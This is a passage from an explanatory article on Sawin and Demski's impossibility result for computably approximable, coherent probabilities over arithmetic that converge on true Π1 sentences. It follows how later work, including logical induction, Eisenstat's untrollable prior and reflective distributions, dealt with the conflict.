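No P satisfies all the assumptions, because requiring the guesses to converge for every sentence contradicts the others. Let D be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to this one: "At the first stage from which the guesses for D never differ from one another by more than ⅛, the guess is below ½." Since the guesses for D converge, there is such a stage, N. The statement that the guesses from N onwards never differ by more than ⅛ is a true Π1 sentence, so P assigns it probability 1. PA can prove that no earlier stage qualifies,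 using two guesses that are too far apart, and it can compute the guess at N.

P(D) must therefore be 1 if the guess at N is below ½, and 0 otherwise. The first case is impossible because no guess from N onwards would exceed ⅝, and the second is impossible because no guess from N onwards would be below ⅜.

So the theorem as Demski reported it is true only because nothing meets its conditions. But the argument about φ still applies to programs whose guesses may never settle for some sentences. Suppose the guesses tend to 1 for every sentence that PA together with the true Π1 sentences proves, and to 0 for every sentence it refutes. If φ were false, its guesses would tend to 0, which would make it true. So φ is true, and its guesses drop below every positive threshold infinitely often, whether or not they settle at 0. The report's abstract mentions only "some plausible coherence properties",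 which may mean weaker conditions of this kind.

Programs can meet these weaker conditions. At stage n, one such program discards every Π1 sentence for which it has found a counterexample below n. It then goes through the first n proofs, in a fixed order, from PA and the remaining Π1 sentences. Its guess for A is 1 if the first proof that settles A proves it, 0 if that proof refutes it, and ½ if no proof settles A. When A follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, any earlier refutation of A must use a false Π1 sentence, which the program eventually discards. The guesses for A then stay at 1. But for φ, the program must return to 0 infinitely often, each time because of a refutation that uses a false Π1 sentence.

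### How bad the result is

Demski called the error rather severe. The purpose of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics is to keep credence moderate where knowledge runs out, and a probability of 0 for a true sentence defeats that purpose. An agent that gives φ a probability below one in a million would accept $1 in return for a promise to pay $1,000,000 if φ is true. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, call it dogmatism to give a consistent sentence probability 0, because conditioning on later evidence can never raise that probability.

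Demski also thought that some of these failures were tolerable, because they correspond to failures that a reflective system cannot avoid. The sentence φ is an example. Its negation states that the guesses for φ eventually stay above some positive number. If P exists, this is equivalent to saying that φ has a probability above 0, and hence that the negation has a probability below 1. So the negation is a version of H, the sentence in the 2013 paper's system that is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1. A reflective system assigns probability 1 to H, just as P would to φ's negation. An error about a sentence built to refer to the system's own guesses may do little harm in practice.

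But Demski warned that there could be many more errors, and there are infinitely many. If only finitely many true Π2 sentences had guesses that kept returning towards 0, a program could store those sentences and guess 1 for each. Applying the argument to the corrected program would produce another such sentence. The argument doesn't show that a familiar conjecture, such as the twin prime conjecture, would be among these sentences.

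Participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop, which Sawin also attended, preferred to avoid very low probabilities. Hahn lists four properties they wanted in a prior. One is that a sentence of length ℓ should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to be 0, so that using the prior does not mean dismissing a statement that might turn out to be true. Demski's process has this property. The drawback is that, for a conjecture such as Goldbach's, a minimum probability for the existence of a counterexample keeps the probability of the conjecture below 1.

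### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

Readers on LessWrong asked whether Sawin's result was a special case of a 1982 theorem by Gaifman and Snir, which also produces a Π2 sentence with probability 0. Alex Mennen looked into it and thought that the theorem probably did not cover Sawin's result. The definitions in the 1982 paper support that view.

Gaifman and Snir added symbols for empirical facts, such as "toss number v lands heads", to the language of arithmetic. Every probability function in their framework assigns probability 1 to all true sentences of pure arithmetic, so arithmetic cannot define any of these functions as a whole. Gaifman and Snir call a function definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 does not".

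By their theorem, every definable function assigns probability 0 to one particular consistent Π2 sentence. This sentence is true if and only if the tosses landing heads are exactly those whose numbers encode true sentences of arithmetic. If a definable function gave it a positive probability, then a sentence ψ of arithmetic would be true exactly when there was a positive probability that the tosses encode truth and the toss numbered 'ψ' lands heads. That would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

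Both arguments rely on the complexity of a Π2 sentence and on limits to what arithmetic can define. But the 1982 sentence is about an empirical sequence and could be true or false. A function in that framework never gives probability 0 to a true sentence of pure arithmetic, which is the error that Sawin's theorem predicts. The paper does contain a related general lesson, that a definable probability can always be made less dogmatic if it is also made more complex.

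### First proposals for a way out

Demski's main suggestion was to weaken coherence. The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which shows that an agent with incoherent betting odds will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that every bet is eventually settled. A bet on an undecidable sentence may never be, and if the agent allows for that, the probabilities of A and not-A can sum to less than 1. φ could then still have probability 0, but its negation could have probability 0 too. A probability of 0 would mean that the system has no support for φ, rather than that it is certain φ is false, as under ordinary coherence.

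At the workshop, Marcello Herreshoff proposed an extreme version in which Demski's process draws only Π1 sentences. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so a process that starts from PA keeps exactly the true ones. The resulting theory proves every true Σ2 sentence, which preserves the system's partial knowledge of its own guesses. It leaves some true Π2 sentences undecided, so the probabilities of proving and refuting them are both 0.

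The proposal removes the false certainty, but the argument about D still applies. If a program's guesses converged to the chance of a proof for every sentence, the theory would settle the sentence D for those guesses, which leads to the same contradiction. So the chances of proof defined by Herreshoff's process are not approximable. Demski thought the proposal might be too limiting, but hoped that a milder weakening of coherence would keep the advantages of Π1 convergence. MIRI released Sawin and Demski's report in December 2014.

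## How later work dealt with the conflict

### The December 2013 workshop

Sawin was one of thirteen participants in MIRI's workshop in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December 2013. One theme was how a reasoner should change its probabilities as mathematical evidence comes in. In an example from *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, someone unsure of the twin prime conjecture becomes very slightly more confident in it with each new largest known pair of twin primes.

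Hahn lists the properties that participants wanted in a prior. It should give at least a minimum probability to every sentence that might be true. A program should be able to compute it for any finite set of sentences, and it should tend to a coherent limit as the set grows. It should also handle statistics sensibly. For example, if the reasoner knows only that 90 percent of a long list of sentences are true, each should have a probability of about 0.9.

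Paul Christiano noticed that Demski's prior fails this last test. Suppose no axiom connects the sentences Q(1), Q(2), …, Q(10^100), and the process has already accepted that exactly 90 percent of them are true. It is equally likely to draw each Q or its negation, so after it has settled about 2 × 10^99 of them, about 10^99 are false. The 90 percent statement allows no more false ones, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must be true. This gives the right total, but the process tends to draw short sentences first, so any Q(c) whose number c has a short description gets a probability of about 0.5.

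A reader objected that this is not how conditioning works. If the process drew only the Q's and their negations, every pattern of truth values would be equally likely, and conditioning on the statistical statement would give each Q a probability of exactly 0.9. But the process also draws compound sentences. Because 10^100 fair coin tosses are so unlikely to come up 90 percent heads, conditioning mostly selects runs that drew the statistical statement, or something that implies it, early. Some of these runs drew a simple rule, such as "Q(n) is true unless 10 divides n", and they give an arbitrary Q(n) about the right probability. If the sequence follows no simple rule, the short cases may still be closer to 0.5.

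One participant called this a problem of specialization, which means reasoning from a general statement to a single case. Sawin's theorem concerns generalization, which means reasoning from single cases to a general statement, so solving one problem would not solve the other. The workshop produced several ideas for a better prior, including Christiano's suggestion of maximizing a quantity similar to entropy, but Hahn considered none of them a complete proposal.

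### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Three later constructions keep approximability and a coherent limit but give up Π1 convergence. In one, Scott Garrabrant, Benja Fallenstein and Demski changed what Demski's process draws. A universal computer, which can run any program, reads an endless string of random bits and prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences already kept, the process keeps all of it. Otherwise, it discards the list. Either way, it then repeats the step with fresh bits. An infinite set of axioms, such as PA's induction axioms, can enter in a single step because a short program can print them all.

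As with Demski's original process, a program can only approximate this one. At stage t, it tries 2^t random inputs, runs the computer for 2^t steps on each, and searches for contradictions for a time that grows much faster than 2^t.

As in Demski's prior, every sentence consistent with the starting axioms has positive probability, because some inputs make the computer print that sentence and nothing else. No true Π2 sentence has probability 0, but the probability of a true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove stays below 1.

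### Logical induction

An approximable prior can have a sensible limit and still produce poor guesses for a very long time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for the guesses themselves, treating each one as a price. On day n, a share in the sentence A costs Pₙ(A) dollars, and it is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Each day, a process publishes a few more theorems of PA, while traders buy and sell shares at the current prices.

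Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the process publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader has had at most $50 at stake and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. If the process publishes the theorem "A or B", the twenty shares must be worth at least $10, even if PA proves neither A nor B.

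The definition therefore values a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A trader is efficient if it can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

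Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that this is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. The usual version would require a reasoner to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The new criterion forbids only unlimited losses to efficient opponents who take limited risks.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing number of traders, each with a fixed budget, into one large trader, then searches for prices that leave this trader with almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler version of Kakutani's, guarantees that such prices exist if orders change continuously with prices. Without that condition, a trader could buy "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would be stable. The algorithm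 is far too slow for practical use.

Many properties of the prices follow because a trader could otherwise exploit the market. If the price of A kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must tend to a limit. If the price of a theorem tended to 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain about 10 cents on each. Prices that broke the other laws of probability would allow similar trades, so the limiting probabilities are coherent and give every theorem of PA probability 1. The argument about the sentence D shows that they can't also give every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

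Another theorem shows how widely Π1 convergence fails. If PA does not prove A, the limiting probability of A is below 1, and if PA does not refute A, it is above 0. Suppose PA does not refute A, but A's price tends to 0. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 but collects more and more shares. Since the published theorems never rule out A, there is always a possible world in which every share pays $1, so the trader exploits the market. The same strategy, applied to the negation of A, keeps A's price from tending to 1 if PA does not prove A.

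### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the Π1 sentence that PA is consistent. The limiting probability of Con(PA) therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, whereas Π1 convergence would require it to be 1.

A logical inductor, meaning any sequence of prices that meets the criterion, becomes confident about bounded versions of Con(PA). For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. Con(PA) itself remains uncertain because the published theorems are compatible with nonstandard models in which an infinitely large "number" encodes a contradiction.

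A program could reach the same confidence by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would treat many inconsistent theories as consistent for a long time. A logical inductor does better when an efficient program lists inconsistent theories. The probability it assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

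Demski had hoped that certainty about consistency would let an AI adopt stronger axioms. A logical inductor never assigns Con(PA) a high enough probability to take this step itself. But the probability is positive, so a user can condition the prices on Con(PA) to get a logical inductor for PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom.

If the guesses are market prices, the sentence φ from the proof of Sawin's theorem states that its own price falls below every positive threshold infinitely often. If PA proved φ, the price would tend to 1, which would make φ false. If PA refuted φ, the price would tend to 0, which would make φ true. Since PA proves only true sentences, it does neither, and the price tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1. So φ is false but keeps a positive probability, which Π1 convergence would not allow.

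### How the 2016 paper cites the theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues review seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They state that no reasoner can have all three of computable approximability, coherence in the limit and "Gaifman inductivity", their name for what amounts to Π1 convergence. The argument about D proves that these three conflict.

Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Sawin and Demski with showing that even "a very weak form" of coherence is enough for a conflict if a reasoner must also avoid extreme probabilities for sentences that can't be proved or disproved. This supports the view that the 2013 report assumed less than full coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that their own algorithm cannot have Gaifman inductivity, because it has the other properties. They also cite the report for the claim that no program can approximate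 the prior proposed by Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues.

### An "untrollable" prior

A more traditional reasoner would start with a prior and condition on each theorem it learns. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a 2018 post, describes a weakness of this approach. If the prior is computable, someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push the reasoner's belief in a sentence up and down as often as they like, while telling it only truths.

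Sam Eisenstat found a prior that prevents this. It draws sentences at random, as Demski's does, but rejects a sentence only if truth tables reveal a contradiction, which a program can always check. Eisenstat also interpreted the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner will learn the sentences. When the reasoner learns A as its nth theorem, it conditions on "the nth sentence drawn is A", which carries more information than A alone.

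Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing A in a single draw. While A is undecided, the next draw might be A, so the probability of A is at least μ(A). The next draw might instead be not A, so the probability of A is at most 1 − μ(not A). These bounds hold whatever order the reasoner learns theorems in. If the reasoner eventually learns every theorem of PA, its probabilities converge to a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order.

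The bounds also hold in the limit for every sentence that PA leaves undecided. The probability of Con(PA) therefore stays below 1, and the probability of a true Π2 sentence never falls to 0. Like the other two constructions, Eisenstat's prior gives up Π1 convergence, but its reasoner updates by exact conditioning.

### Self-knowledge without Π1 convergence

Π1 convergence was appealing partly because it would make a system certain of facts about its own limiting probabilities. Logical inductors instead learn about their current prices. In an efficiently generated list of sentences, the nth sentence has some price on day n. If that price is between a and b, and not too close to either, the day-n price of the statement that it lies between a and b tends to 1 as n grows. This also holds for self-referential sentences. If a sentence states that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its price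 on that day tends to 80 cents as n grows.

By the end of 2015, Eisenstat and a co-author had found an approximable system that satisfies the full reflection principle of the 2013 paper. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* expresses probability with a formula of arithmetic instead of the new symbol used in the 2013 paper. The system is also coherent, so it cannot have Π1 convergence. This kind of self-knowledge therefore does not depend on Π1 convergence.

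The system first searches for a proof, in a base theory such as PA, that its probabilities do not fit some finite description. If it finds one, it outputs probabilities that do fit the description. The base theory could then prove both that the probabilities fit and that they do not, so if the theory is consistent, the search finds nothing. In that case the system uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts, to output a reflective P, which exists by Kakutani's theorem. A program can approximate this output by replacing the oracle's answers with guesses that are eventually correct.

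However, the base theory can then prove almost nothing about the probabilities, since it can't rule out any finite description of them. This weakens the main reason for wanting such a system, which was to let an agent reason about its own beliefs. One commenter thought this was acceptable as long as the system did not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, because it could still condition on observations of its own probabilities.

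But the system is certain of at least one such falsehood. H, the sentence equivalent to P('H') < 1, is now a sentence of arithmetic. Reflection still requires P(H) = 1, so H is false and its true negation has probability 0. A halting oracle can confirm that a probability is below 1 but may never confirm that it equals 1, so the negation is equivalent to a Π2 sentence. The reflection principle therefore leads to the same kind of error that Sawin derived from Π1 convergence.

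### Recent work on convergence

Computable reasoners can do better when they learn from observations. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider agents that assign computable probabilities to sequences of observations. These agents are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random sequences, which are those that are typical by every test of a certain computable kind.

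Suppose a sequence of observations confirms every case of a general claim, one by one. A sequence this regular counts as random for an agent only if the agent gave it a positive probability at the start, and such an agent becomes certain that every case holds. This is consistent with Sawin's theorem because every position in the sequence has an ordinary number, which leaves no nonstandard case where a counterexample could remain. The agent also needs probabilities only for observations, whereas Sawin's theorem concerns a system that must assign them to all sentences of arithmetic.

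### Sawin after 2013

Sawin returned to number theory. MIRI's lists of named workshop participants run to 2018, but he does not appear in them after December 2013. The lists do not record his views on AI or its risks.
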